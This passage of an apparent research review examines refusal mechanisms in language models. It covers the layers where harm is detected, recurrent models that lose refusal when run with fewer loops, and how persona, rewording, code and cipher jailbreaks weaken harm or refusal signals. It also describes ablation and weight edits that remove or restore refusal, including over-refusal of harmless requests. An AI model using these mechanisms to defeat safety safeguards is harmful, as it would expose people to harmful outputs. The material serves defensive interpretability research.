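*SafeDepth* also reports that 62 of 200 harmful prompts had a positive harm score at layer 20 and still received a harmful answer. The best layer for reading harm can differ from the best layer for controlling refusal. In another example, from *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), harmful and harmless prompts were further apart at layer 7 than at layer 10, but adding and removing the refusal direction worked best at layer 10. In 2024, *Who's asking?*, by Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues, had already found that earlier layers of the 40-layer Llama 2 13B chat held harmful content that did not appear in the final output.

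### A causal study of the late layers

Ganguli and Moraffah (2026), in *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, tried to measure how much of the effect of a harmful prompt passes through each part of the network. They used pairs such as a request to make a bomb and one to make a cake, replaced a component's activations in the harmful run with those from the harmless run, and computed its indirect effect:

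IE = |P(harmful) − P(harmless)| − |P(swapped) − P(harmless)|

Each P is the model's next-token probability distribution, and the bars denote the sum of the absolute differences over the vocabulary. The effect is positive if the swap moves the model's output towards its prediction for the harmless request.

In six models with 16 to 36 layers, the late layers had the largest positive effects and the last layer had a negative one. Late feed-forward blocks mattered most, with an effect of about 0.15 out of a possible 2 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Most attention blocks had almost no effect. Ganguli and Moraffah conclude that late feed-forward blocks produce a refusal signal and that the last layer acts on it.

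The evidence for this is weak. Bombs and cakes differ in topic as well as harm, so a swap can change the prediction without affecting refusal. Base models showed the same pattern, although nobody had trained them to refuse. In the worked example, the most likely first token after a request about making a bomb was "calor", which is not a plausible start to a refusal or an answer.

The whole-layer results also don't match the procedure that the paper describes. Replacing the entire residual stream at any layer should make the rest of the run identical to the harmless one, which would give the maximum effect at every layer. The effect is near zero in the middle of the network, so the swap must have replaced less than the entire stream. The paper still provides some evidence that late feed-forward blocks strongly influence the next word, in line with Nguyen and colleagues' results.

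### Running the same layers fewer times

Some recent models reuse their layers. A recurrent-depth model applies one block of weights f repeatedly to its own output:

hₖ₊₁ = f(hₖ, x)

where x is the input and hₖ is the internal state after k repetitions, or loops. Whoever runs the model can choose the number of loops, and fewer loops cost less. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026), in *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models*, tested whether these savings affect safety. They studied four versions of Ouro, which normally uses four loops, and Huginn-0125, whose developers trained it with an average of 32.

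"Early" in this study means after few repetitions. One Ouro loop passes through the whole stack of layers, so the state after the first loop is not comparable to an early layer of an ordinary model. Huginn has separate entry and exit layers and repeats only its middle block.

Azizi and colleagues trained a probe on the state after each loop and compared the probe's score with the model's behaviour. The "Thinking" versions have had extra training in reasoning. The maths problems are at primary-school level.

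| Model | Loops | Probe AUC for harm | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 1 | 0.960 | 66.4% | 40.0% | 43.3% |
| Ouro-1.4B | 4 | 0.982 | 88.7% | 15.0% | 78.3% |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 1 | 0.967 | 30.6% | 17.3% | 30.8% |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 4 | 0.986 | 87.3% | 4.6% | 77.5% |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 1 | 0.982 | 59.6% | 13.3% | 51.7% |
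| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 4 | 0.989 | 88.5% | 5.0% | 80.0% |

The number of loops barely affects the probe's results but greatly affects refusal. At two loops, which someone might well choose to save money, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking still solved 69.2 per cent of the maths problems, but it helped with 20.5 per cent of harmful requests instead of 3.8 per cent.

The paper's main measure is the refusal gap, the refusal rate for harmful requests minus the rate for harmless ones. In Ouro-1.4B it fell from 0.737 with four loops to 0.264 with one. Slightly more than half of that fall came from refusing more harmless requests, so this model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones declined more than its tendency to refuse. In the two Thinking models, most of the fall came from answering more harmful requests.

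Models often write broken text after one loop, so Azizi and colleagues excluded repetitive answers before scoring. They also compared the probability of a fixed complying sentence with that of a fixed refusal, which requires no generated text. Ouro-1.4B-Thinking gave the complying sentence the higher probability on 40.5 per cent of harmful requests at full depth and 77 per cent after one loop, with almost no change on harmless requests. Ouro-2.6B-Thinking showed no effect on this measure, so the evidence for an effect in that model comes from its written answers.

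As in earlier probing studies, the high AUC could partly reflect the phrasing of benchmark prompts. Even so, whatever the probe detects is present after one loop, but the behaviour that normally accompanies it is much weaker.

### What is missing after one loop

Azizi and colleagues suggest that the refusal direction has not yet settled. The directions they computed after one loop and at full depth had a cosine similarity of 0.41 in Ouro-1.4B, 0.49 in Ouro-1.4B-Thinking and 0.84 in Ouro-2.6B-Thinking. Ouro-2.6B-Thinking also kept the most refusal, which fits their explanation. However, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking lost more of its refusal gap than Ouro-1.4B despite its higher cosine similarity, which does not fit.

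Steering gave similarly mixed results. Removing the refusal direction at full depth cut refusals of harmful requests from 95 to 13 per cent in Ouro-1.4B, but only from 98 to 75 per cent in Ouro-1.4B-Thinking and from 95 to 89 per cent in the larger model. Adding the direction after one loop raised Ouro-1.4B-Thinking's refusals from 32 to 91 per cent on harmful requests and from 49 to 69 per cent on harmless ones. In the other two models, refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose by similar amounts. A missing refusal direction is therefore a good explanation for only some of the behaviour in some of the models.

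Qwen3-1.7B, an ordinary model, kept 63 per cent of its maths accuracy and 89 per cent of its refusal gap after two of its 28 layers were removed. Azizi and colleagues conclude that refusal is the last ability an ordinary model loses, whereas a recurrent model loses it first.

FlexiDepth is a counterexample. It skips layers of an ordinary model and solves 65.7 per cent of the same kind of maths problems, compared with 70.4 per cent for the complete model. However, it gives five times as many harmful replies to disguised requests. Its developers trained it to preserve task performance with layers missing, whereas nobody retrained Qwen3-1.7B after removing its layers. A shortened model may keep mainly what it was trained to do at that length. That would also explain why refusal weakens in Ouro, if its safety training covered only the full number of loops.

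### Training at random depths

In the same study, Azizi and colleagues tested this idea with a training repair. They trained Ouro-1.4B on the same refusal data in three ways, each time adjusting only a small set of added weights. The first version received feedback on the output of the final loop, as in standard training, the second on a weighted mixture of all loops, and the third on one loop picked at random for each example.

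| Training | Harmful requests helped, 1 loop | Harmless requests refused, 1 loop | Refusal gap, 1 loop | Refusal gap, 4 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 40.0% | 0.264 | 0.737 |
| Final loop | 0.9% | 86.5% | 0.118 | 0.741 |
| Mixture of loops | 0.9% | 92.6% | 0.066 | 0.737 |
| Random loop | 0.8% | 58.5% | 0.399 | 0.797 |

All three methods nearly eliminated help with harmful requests after one loop, but the first two did so by making the model refuse almost everything. Random-loop training preserved more of the distinction between harmful and harmless requests. This result held across three random seeds. The average gap after one loop was 0.430 with random loops and 0.066 with the final loop.

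A model that refuses 58.5 per cent of harmless requests is still not much use. At two loops it refused 27.5 per cent, compared with 15.1 per cent for the untrained model. Azizi and colleagues emphasise that maths accuracy at full depth stayed at 78.3 per cent, but after one loop it fell from 43.3 to 30 per cent.

Huginn responded better to random-depth training. It had little safety behaviour to begin with, so it first received standard refusal training. It then helped with 3.1 per cent of harmful requests at full depth, but with 19.4 per cent at four loops. With random-depth training, it helped with at most 4 per cent at every setting from 1 to 32 loops.

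They also tried to fix the problem without training. Ouro has a built-in rule for stopping early when further loops seem unlikely to help, but it used almost the same number of loops on harmful and harmless requests. A hypothetical rule that always picked the lowest successful depth for each request reached a refusal gap of 0.896 with an average of 1.5 loops, better than the full model. Some of that advantage is luck, because the rule tries several depths and counts any success. A rule based only on whether each request was harmful did little better than a fixed depth. The number of loops needed for the right response seems to vary between requests, so even a single model may not decide all refusals at the same point.

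### Does written reasoning move the decision?

If a model settles a refusal before it starts to reason, different chains of thought for the same request should lead to the same outcome. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) tested this in four open reasoning models. For each of 2,446 harmful or borderline requests, they generated five chains of thought and five replies from each chain. They scored every reply from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance, then compared the variation in scores across all 25 replies to a request with the variation within a single chain.

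| Model | Average standard deviation, all replies | Average standard deviation, same chain |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that the reasoning influences the outcome, but some of the drop in standard deviation comes from the smaller sample size. If a model complied with a request 5 per cent of the time regardless of its reasoning, the standard deviation would average about 0.18 over 25 replies but only about 0.1 over five, because most groups of five would contain no compliance. The halving in the two DeepSeek models could therefore overstate the influence of the reasoning.

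The drop in GPT-OSS-20B is too large for this explanation, and individual requests give clearer evidence. For one request about identity theft, the Llama-based model refused in all ten replies from each of three chains and fully complied in all ten from each of the other two. This pattern would be very unlikely if the chain made no difference.

To find where in the chain the outcome settles, they selected requests like this one and let the model continue from longer and longer parts of its reasoning. In the Llama-based model, the first sentence often settled the outcome. Openings that described someone asking for help with a crime usually led to refusals, while others with nearly the same meaning led to compliance. The same sentences had broadly similar effects in the Qwen-based model, which learned from the same larger model. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome settled more gradually.

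The difference may be because GPT-OSS-20B's developers trained it to reason about safety policies, whereas the DeepSeek models learned by imitating another model's reasoning, though the models also differ in size and architecture. Because Yamaguchi and colleagues chose requests for which the chain of thought mattered, the results don't show how often it matters in ordinary use. GPT-OSS-20B's low variation across all replies suggests that its answer to most requests in the set was predictable from the prompt. The model may still have decided during its chain of thought, since different chains can reach the same conclusion.

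Reblitz-Richardson made this model refuse harmless requests by supplying the start of an analysis, and also did the reverse, turning six of ten refusals into answers. Together with the steering results from Sarvam-30B, this is good evidence that a reasoning model's decision to refuse can still be open after the model has read the prompt.

A refusal may also take shape during generation in models that do not reason at length first. Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026), in *What the model knows but does not say*, gave unsafe clinical requests to Gemma-3-27B and used a second model to translate its activations into plain language. The translations contained safety concerns while Gemma was still processing the request, but an explicit refusal appeared only during generation. As with the logit lens, the absence of a refusal from the translation does not prove that the outcome was still undecided.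 Hauke and colleagues also acknowledge that the translating model may add content that was not in the activations.

### The depths compared

For models that answer directly, the best estimate is that refusal becomes hard to change between the middle of the network and about two-thirds of the way up, and later layers produce the wording. Few studies have tested this by changing the harm signal at several layers, so the estimate depends mainly on results from Llama models. In reasoning models, a similar depth may matter within each forward pass, but the text the model has already written can change the decision at the next token.

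In the table, "not tested" means the study did not measure that step. The columns use different methods, so the gap between two layer numbers does not measure how long a decision takes. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers, although one published table lists 40.

| Study | Model | Layers | Where harm is readable | Where changing the signal loses force | Where the refusal is written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Llama-2-7b-chat | 32 | By layer 4, though phrasing may explain it | Not tested | After about layer 24 |
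| Frank | Qwen3-8B | 36 | Layers 15–16, for political sensitivity | Not tested layer by layer | Heads from layer 17 on, with the largest direct push at 35 |
| Kompella and Mahajan | Sarvam-30B | 19 | Middle layers, with a shared direction across languages at 11 | Gradually, most steeply around 11–12 | Layers 14–18, mainly 18 |
| *SafeDepth* | Llama-3-8B | 32 | AUROC of 0.946 at layer 16 | Not tested, but skipping or running layer 20 or 21 can reverse the reply | Not tested |
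| Reblitz-Richardson | Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | Not tested layer by layer | Around layers 15–16, when taking harm out | Not located by layer |
| Ganguli and Moraffah | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 28 | Not tested | Not tested | Late feed-forward blocks, on weak evidence |
| Azizi and colleagues | Ouro-1.4B | One stack, run 4 times | After the first full pass | Not tested loop by loop | Refusal gap near its full value by the third pass |

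## When a model answers a harmful request, which stage has failed?

Suppose a model writes a phishing email to steal people's bank passwords. The reply alone does not show which stage failed. The model may not have detected the harm, or may have detected it too late to affect the reply. It may have detected the harm in time, but the detection did not lead to a refusal. Or it may have been heading for a refusal that another part of the network overrode.

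To tell these failures apart, a researcher has to measure the harm signal and the refusal signal separately, then change one of them and see whether the refusal comes back:

| Failure | What the activations show | What should restore the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Harm not detected | Harm signal no higher than for harmless requests, in both prompt and reply | Adding the harm signal |
| Harm detected too late | Harm signal appears, but at a later layer or token than usual | Adding the harm signal earlier, but not where it first appears |
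| Harm not routed to refusal | Normal harm signal, weak refusal signal | Adding the refusal signal, but not strengthening the harm signal |
| Refusal overridden | Both signals appear, then the refusal signal falls or other components cancel it | Removing the components that oppose refusal |

Most studies make the measurements in the middle column, but few carry out the interventions in the last one. The boundaries between stages are also blurred. If a prompt halves the harm signal and the model then answers, the failure could be in detection, because the signal was too weak, or in routing, because the threshold for refusal was too high.

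### Harm detected without a refusal

Routing can fail on ordinary requests. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, harmful requests that the model accepted still grouped with the harmful ones it refused at the end of the request. Hauke and colleagues found something similar when they translated Gemma-3-27B's activations into plain language. While the model was reading the request, a safety concern appeared for 11 of the 14 unsafe clinical requests it later refused, all six it answered, and none of 20 harmless requests.

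By contrast, explicit refusal appeared during reading for only five of the 14 refused requests. During generation, it appeared for all 14 and for none of the six requests the model answered. The early concern therefore marked a request as unsafe without predicting whether the model would refuse. Six failures are too few to show how common this is.

*LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* extends the finding to harmful requests that someone has reworded or disguised to get an answer. At the same two token positions as before, their refusal scores were negative overall. For some kinds of manipulation, however, the harmfulness scores stayed high, so the failure in those cases came after detection.

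The paper's abstract limits the claim to some methods, but the conference slides apply it to manipulated prompts in general. The scores support only the narrower claim.

Zhao and colleagues also examined models that had been fine-tuned, or trained further, to comply with harmful requests. According to the abstract, this had minimal impact on how the models represented harmfulness. (One sentence in the LessWrong post describes the fine-tuned model as viewing harmful instructions as harmless, but this contradicts both the sentence before it and the abstract.) The result makes sense, because this kind of training changes a model only as far as its replies require, and a model can stop refusing without losing its representation of harm.

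What happens to the refusal signal is less clear. The project page reports that fine-tuning had little effect on harmfulness or refusal scores. If so, the fine-tuned models answer despite a refusal signal at the end of the prompt, and the failure comes after routing.

Skipping computation can also weaken refusal, as it did in FlexiDepth. *SafeDepth* also tested DiffSkip, which skips only feed-forward blocks. DiffSkip gave harmful replies to 31.3 per cent of the requests, nearly four times the complete model's rate, so refusal seems to depend on these blocks as well as on attention heads. But restoring certain skipped layers in FlexiDepth increased harmful replies, which suggests that some layers make refusal less likely.

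### Early heads fail while later heads keep responding

If only routing fails, the early layers should respond to harm as usual and something later should go wrong. Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, found almost the opposite in Llama-3-8B and Llama-2-7B. From about 10,000 manipulated prompts, they got only 176 pairs for Llama-3 and 378 for Llama-2 in which the model refused the plain request but answered the manipulated version.

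They took a refusal direction from the middle layers and traced it back through the weights to each earlier attention head. A head's score is

s = o · r

where o is the head's output near the end of the prompt and r is the refusal direction translated into that head's own output space. A high score means that the head contributes to refusal. They then compared the distributions of scores for two kinds of prompt, using the overlap

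∫ min(p(x), q(x)) dx

where p and q are the two distributions. The overlap is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. A head counted as responsive to harm if its overlap between harmless and plainly harmful requests was below 0.5.

In the first 13 layers of Llama-3, which have 416 attention heads, 80 of the responsive heads behaved much the same on manipulated prompts, 21 contributed less to refusal, and 17 contributed more. The corresponding counts for Llama-2 were 43, 20 and 19. In both models, most of the heads that contributed less were in the first four layers, while those that contributed more were mainly in layers 5 to 12.

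Suppressing the weakened heads was enough to make both models answer most of the plainly harmful requests they normally refuse, whereas suppressing random heads rarely did. Yin and colleagues don't claim that real manipulation works only this way.

This complicates the idea that early layers detect harm and later layers act on it. The early heads evidently contribute to refusal, and the signals that remain in the middle layers cannot make up for losing them. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025), which studies a model that can reply with or without written reasoning, also found that the most influential heads supporting refusal were in the lower layers. A component's depth therefore doesn't show whether it helps detect harm or helps produce the refusal. Refusal may depend on evidence added up from several depths, including simple vocabulary cues in the first few layers.

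Yin and colleagues divided each head's score among the prompt's tokens to see why the two groups of heads behave differently. The words of the original harmful request contributed about equally in both groups. The text added by the manipulation lowered the scores of the weakened heads by about 1.5 standard deviations and raised those of the strengthened heads by about the same amount.

The early heads still responded to the harmful words, but the manipulation added other text that pushed their total the other way. The strengthened heads may likewise be responding to the manipulation's wording rather than to harm. Part of this contrast arises because Yin and colleagues grouped heads by whether manipulation lowered or raised their scores. The heads whose scores stayed the same are better evidence that a harm signal survives.

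The surviving signal is also weaker. Average activity along the refusal direction in the middle layers was 44 per cent lower for manipulated prompts than for plain ones in Llama-2, and 28 per cent lower in Llama-3. Removing the strengthened heads reduced the remaining activity by a further 18 per cent in Llama-2 and 14 per cent in Llama-3, so most of it came from other parts of the model. The measure ignores sign, so it also counts heads that push against refusal as active.

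The number of heads in each group depends heavily on the cutoff. In Llama-3, a cutoff of 0.4 gives seven weakened and eight strengthened heads, while 0.6 gives 45 and 51. The paper's refusal direction also has the same ambiguity as Arditi's, so what persists in the middle layers could be a sign of harm or part of a refusal too weak to stop the model from answering.

The analysis also stops at layer 12 in Llama-3 and layer 14 in Llama-2, before the layers where refusal becomes hard to change. It would have missed a failure in a later layer or in the feed-forward blocks.

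### Prompts that suppress the harm signal

Some manipulated prompts seem to prevent detection itself. *HARC* measured harm and refusal signals at layer 27 of Llama-3.1-8B for three kinds of manipulated prompt that had produced harmful answers:

| Kind of manipulation | Harm signal in the prompt | Refusal signal in the prompt | Harm signal in the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving the model a persona | Present | Suppressed | Strong |
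| Rewording the request | Lower than for harmless prompts | Present | Strong |
| Presenting the request as code | Close to harmless prompts | Close to harmless prompts | Moderate |

With the persona prompts, the model detects harm but this doesn't lead it to refuse, which matches Zhao's account. When the request looks like code, the model shows hardly any sign of detecting harm while reading it, which suggests that detection failed.

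The reworded prompts are harder to classify because their harm signal is low but their refusal signal is present, and yet the model answers. This doesn't fit Zhao's finding that end-of-template activations cluster by what the model goes on to do. Something later may have overridden the refusal, or the refusal direction may also respond to cautious language. *HARC* suggests that the reworded requests resemble educational or safety-related text, which could lower the harm signal and make the prompts sound cautious.

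The pattern is less clear in Qwen-2.5-7B. In one analysis, reworded prompts had moderate to high values for both signals relative to a baseline. In another, which used cosine similarity across layers, their harm signal was negative. Whether detection failed in this model seems to depend on the measure.

An older study, *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024), measured similarity to a harmfulness direction at each token. In a plain harmful request to Vicuna 13B, the similarity started very low and rose rapidly towards the end. In manipulated versions, it was much lower at the end of the instruction. As evidence that the direction represents harmfulness, the paper shows that adding it makes models refuse harmless questions. But Zhao and colleagues later found that adding a refusal direction has the same effect, so the lower similarity could reflect weaker refusal rather than weaker detection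 of harm.

The diagnosis also depends on where researchers measure the signal. *HARC* measures harm at the last token of the user's instruction, which in a long manipulated prompt may be far from the harmful words. A low value there could mean that the model never represented the harm, or that the signal was present at the harmful words but attention didn't carry it to the last token. Only measurements at every token could separate these cases.

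### Harm that appears only later

In all three kinds of manipulated prompt, the harm signal was stronger once the model was writing its answer. For persona and reworded prompts, it reached about the level seen for plain harmful requests. *HARC* concludes that the model recognises harmful content while generating it, but too late to change course.

The first part of this conclusion is plausible, because a harmful answer gives the model undisguised harmful text to read. The size of the recovery is less certain, because *HARC* reports the signal for each kind of prompt at the token where it peaks, which overstates its strength over the whole reply.

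The refusal signal also returned during the reply, which is odd, because harmful answers should score low on a direction that separates refusals from harmful answers.

Showing that the signal comes too late requires an intervention. One could strengthen the harm signal at successive tokens of the reply and record when this stops producing refusals. If strengthening it halfway through a harmful answer still made the model break off, the problem would be routing rather than timing.

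A model can also detect harm at too late a layer. Frank tested requests written in a simple cipher on Qwen3-8B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B. The models mostly decoded the text or treated it as a puzzle. The detection signal, measured at its peak layer, was 66 per cent weaker than for plain text in Qwen, which was tested with political questions. It was 88 per cent weaker in Phi and 70 per cent weaker in Gemma, which were tested with safety prompts.

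At the layer where the gate head reads the signal, the encoded requests scored about the same as harmless ones. The gate also had less influence. In the necessity test, swapping its activation between sensitive and neutral prompts had about 99 per cent less effect in Phi and Gemma, and 70 per cent less in Qwen.

Deeper in Phi, at layers 24 to 29, the score for encoded requests rose above the score for harmless ones. The model may have recovered the harmful meaning only after the gate's layer, or the rise could be a side effect of processing a cipher. Frank does not claim that the model recovered the meaning, so the failure could be late detection or no detection.

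He then gave the gate in Phi the activation it has for the same request in plain text. Refusals rose from 0 to 58 out of 120, by an automated count that no person checked. This effect is surprisingly large, because altering the same head barely affected refusals of plain requests. Other routes to refusal may compensate when the gate fails on a plain request, while the cipher may weaken every route at once, so that restoring one is often enough to make the model refuse.

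The same experiment produced no refusals in Qwen, even when Frank restored up to ten heads. But by the automated count, Qwen had refused only nine of the 120 plain-text requests, so there was little refusal behavior to restore.

### A refusal that starts and then disappears

*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* describes what looks like an overridden refusal. A probe trained to predict refusal was applied at every token of the prompt and the written reasoning. In several reasoning models that often answer harmful requests, the refusal score rose and stayed high for most of the reasoning, at about the same level as in safer models. It then dropped sharply at the last few tokens, the fixed tokens that close the reasoning before the answer begins. Safer models showed little or no drop.

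However, the high score may not represent refusal. The probe's examples of refusal came from a benchmark of harmful requests and its other examples from ordinary conversations, so it could have learned to detect harm, or text that discusses harm. In that case, the drop would show that the reasoning discussed harm but this information did not reach the final tokens, which is a failure of routing.

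Interventions support an override more strongly. Removing a small fraction of heads that lower the refusal score reduced harmful answers to below 10 per cent in poorly aligned models. Cutting the reasoning short also made the drop in the refusal score smaller and refusals more frequent. Weakening the late attention that opposes refusal in Sarvam-30B had a similar effect. These components hold refusal back, but weakening them could restore refusals whether the refusal signal started strong or was weak all along.

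### Which failure each account explains

Failed routing best explains why models answer plainly harmful requests and why persona prompts can get them to comply. It probably also explains why models fine-tuned to comply do so, unless fine-tuning leaves their refusal signal intact too. Sarvam-30B's weaker refusals in some languages may be another failure after detection.

A failure to detect harm during reading better explains why models answer harmful requests presented as code, and perhaps some reworded ones. The same kind of manipulation can cause either failure. Zhao and colleagues used the harm signal in Qwen2 to classify persuasive prompts that had succeeded, and about three-quarters registered as harmful. The model failed after detection on those prompts, and the harm signal was too weak on the rest.

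Late detection is a reasonable explanation when harm becomes readable only in the reply, and it may also explain why models answer encoded requests. Some reasoning models may override a refusal signal, but the evidence that they first reach a full one is weak.

Yin's results don't fit any one category, because the heads that fail both respond to harm and contribute to refusal. The results may explain how a prompt can prevent a refusal while leaving much of the harm signal intact. If refusal depends on a total built up across layers, manipulation can succeed by bringing that total below the refusal threshold, even if it doesn't hide the harm or break a particular link.

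## Can behaviour be edited by changing one stage and not the other?

If detection and routing are separate, editing them should have different side effects. Weakening a model's representation of fraud might lead it to write a phishing email, but should also make it worse at warning a user about a suspicious message, because refusing and warning both use the same concept. If the edit instead breaks the link from fraud to refusal, the model should write the email and still recognise a scam.

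Zhao's reply inversion test supports the first prediction on a small scale, since adding the harmfulness direction changed both whether models refused and how they answered a question about harm. Goel and colleagues provide the cleanest evidence for the second prediction. Steering against one refusal feature restored nearly all of Claude 3.5 Haiku's correct answers, so the model still had the knowledge. Both tests used narrow question formats. Political censorship is a broader test because the edited model has to state facts that anyone can check.

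### Removing political sensitivity

Frank removed the political-sensitivity direction from four models. He reports that GLM-4-9B, DeepSeek-R1-7B and Phi-4-mini then gave accurate answers, while Qwen3-8B invented events. People coded the replies, with 32 per condition for the first three models together:

| Reply | Three models, unedited | Three models, political direction removed | Qwen3-8B, political direction removed | Qwen3-8B, safety direction removed |
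|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 46.9% | 53.1% | 1% | 0% |
| Partly accurate | 15.6% | 21.9% | 0% | 13% |
| Evasive | 18.8% | 12.5% | 1% | 23% |
| Wrong event | 0% | 0% | 39% | 0% |

The rise from 46.9 to 53.1 per cent amounts to two more accurate replies. The three models answered accurately after the edit, but almost as accurately before it, so there was little censorship to remove. DeepSeek's model would have been a harder test in Chinese, because it produced propaganda in 78 per cent of its replies to questions in that language.

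The edit may also have removed less than it seems to. When Frank recomputed the political direction from resampled prompts, the new versions had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the original from layer 12 up in Qwen3-8B, but only 0.58 to 0.83 in Phi and 0.55 to 0.80 in GLM. He attributes the instability to Phi and GLM having no political routing. It also means that the direction he removed from them may have been rather noisy, and removing a noisy direction would leave their knowledge intact however knowledge and policy are related.

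Frank reports a 72 per cent rate of invented answers in Qwen. This includes wrong dates (20 per cent) and filler that lost the topic (14 per cent), as well as wrong events. His edits reversed the signal instead of only removing it, and a change that strong could damage any model. But general damage doesn't explain the wrong events, because the same treatment of Qwen's safety direction produced none.

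Frank concludes that Qwen entangles factual knowledge with its censorship policy. A simpler explanation is that he edited the detection stage. He computed the direction by comparing questions on sensitive topics with questions on other topics, so it probably carries information about the topic. Removing it should then affect factual recall as well as censorship, as the first prediction says. To show that knowledge and policy are entangled, one would need to find a direction that separates censored from uncensored replies to the same questions, and check that removing it still impairs factual recall.

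The effect of an edit also depends on which questions are used. An edit using a direction computed from Tiananmen questions cut Qwen's refusals on that topic from about 100 per cent to zero. One using a direction computed from eight topics lowered refusals on a broader set only from 23.6 to about 18.4 per cent. This broader direction therefore gives little control over any concept of political sensitivity the model may have.

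Removing Qwen's safety direction also weakened its political censorship, although the two directions are nearly perpendicular (cosine about 0.05). This would make sense if separate detectors for politics and harm feed a common refusal stage. But across the intervention strengths tested, Qwen still refused or evaded in 58 per cent of replies, and none were fully accurate, so the experiment does not show that censorship can be removed while leaving the model's knowledge intact.

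Qwen's political direction did not transfer to GLM. Its cosine with GLM's own political direction was 0.004, and applying it to GLM changed the number of refusals from five to four out of 48. Frank takes this as evidence that each company's training creates its own routing. However, he tested only one pair of models, and GLM refused too rarely to show much of an effect. The axes of activation space are also largely arbitrary, so the cosine could be near zero even if both models encoded the same concept and used it in the same way.

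GLM-Z1-9B, which Frank did not edit, provides better evidence that policy can vary while knowledge stays the same. It answered all 32 sensitive questions accurately and in detail in English, but refused some questions on the same topics in Chinese.

A drop in refusals does not show that an edit has made a model more truthful, though. Qwen3-8B refused four of 16 sensitive questions in Chinese and the newer Qwen3.5-4B refused none, but an automated judge gave the newer model's answers the maximum propaganda score of 5, compared with 4.83 for Qwen3-8B's. An edit that removes a model's refusals might likewise replace them with propaganda.

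### What an edit costs in fluency

Kompella and Mahajan compared ways of making Sarvam-30B refuse more of the harmful requests it had answered. To estimate the damage, they measured perplexity, which indicates how badly a model predicts ordinary text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln p(xᵢ))

Here N is the number of tokens and p(xᵢ) is the probability the model assigned to token i given the tokens before it. A perplexity of 15, roughly the unedited model's score on Wikipedia text, means the model's predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among 15 equally likely tokens.

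The edits targeted the late components that they had linked to writing or opposing refusals:

| Edit | New refusals | Perplexity, relative to unedited model |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the opposing attention | 54% | 1.09 |
| Cut the opposing attention to a quarter | 37% | 1.92 |
| Double the experts that write the refusal | 50%, in a test of six | 2.16 |
| Triple the one expert that every token uses | 0% | 23.7 |
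| Edit the eight heads most linked to the opposition | 3% | 1.01 |
| Ablate the top four of these heads | 0% | 0.94 |

Halving the opposing attention had little side effect, with the model refusing only one of 35 harmless requests. Kompella and Mahajan compare it to releasing a brake. In contrast, amplifying the components that write the refusal pushes activations outside their usual range and garbles the text. Even the 50 per cent in the third row consists of degraded replies rather than clean refusals.

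The comparison to a brake is only partly accurate. Cutting the opposing attention to a quarter nearly doubled perplexity and produced fewer refusals than halving it. The attention must also do something useful, and the edit works only within a limited range.

Editing individual heads had no measurable effect, as the judge counted 3 per cent of replies as refusals both with and without the edits. This result is weak because most replies in the test ran out of tokens before reaching a verdict. It is consistent with Frank's experiment on Phi, where changing one head had no detectable effect on refusals but changing ten had a large one.

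Adding the harm direction at layer 10 also restored many refusals, and it affected only 4 per cent of harmless requests. Kompella and Mahajan did not measure perplexity for this edit, so the most useful comparison for choosing which stage to edit is missing. The layer 10 edit could raise perplexity more or less than the late edit. Perplexity on English Wikipedia is also a limited test for a repair meant mainly for Indian languages.

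In Qwen3-30B-A3B, weakening the opposing attention left perplexity unchanged, while amplifying the writer raised it by 20 per cent. Amplification added at most 24 percentage points to the refusal rate before the model broke down. No refusal rate is reported for weakening the attention in this model, so it is not yet clear whether doing so is a useful repair.

### Selective changes to the weights

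Steering has to run every time someone uses the model. Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, instead made a permanent change to fewer than 5 per cent of a model's weights. They first scored parts of the feed-forward blocks by their influence on refusal-like text. They then trained two copies of the model on the same harmful prompts, one to refuse and one to comply, changing only the highest-scoring parts. The edited weights are

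θ′ = θ + α(θ⁺ − θ⁻)

where θ is the original model, θ⁺ the refusing copy, θ⁻ the complying copy and α the strength of the edit. Subtracting the copies should cancel what both learned from the prompts and leave the difference between refusing and complying.

Editing the weights of only the important parts of Llama-3.1-8B raised its refusals of requests about crime from 42.2 to 83.6 per cent, and its refusals of harmless requests from 1.2 to 2.6 per cent. Ordinary steering reached a similar rate on harmful requests but made the model refuse 25 per cent of harmless ones. With the same kind of weight edit but no selection of important parts, the model refused 86 per cent of harmful requests and 15.4 per cent of harmless ones.

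Across six models and five categories of harm, the edited models refused between 0.6 and 12.8 per cent of harmless requests, up from at most 1.4 per cent before editing. Scores on general knowledge and maths changed little in the two models that Kasliwal and colleagues tested for this. The ability to follow precise instructions fell by up to 8.5 points, with the largest drop in Llama after the edit for sexual content. All the results come from a single training run per setting.

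The edits were less selective between categories than the title implies. In Llama, the edit for hate speech raised refusals of health prompts from 50 to 80 per cent, and the edit for crime raised refusals of legal prompts from 65 to 100 per cent. This would happen if different concepts of harm shared a route to refusal, and the parts selected for different categories did overlap heavily. Someone who wanted a model to refuse only one kind of request would have to find an earlier point where the categories are still separate.

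### Does finding a mechanism show where to edit?

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that causal tracing results did not predict which layer of a model to edit to change a fact. Causal tracing is a form of activation patching that finds where a model carries a fact as it processes a sentence.

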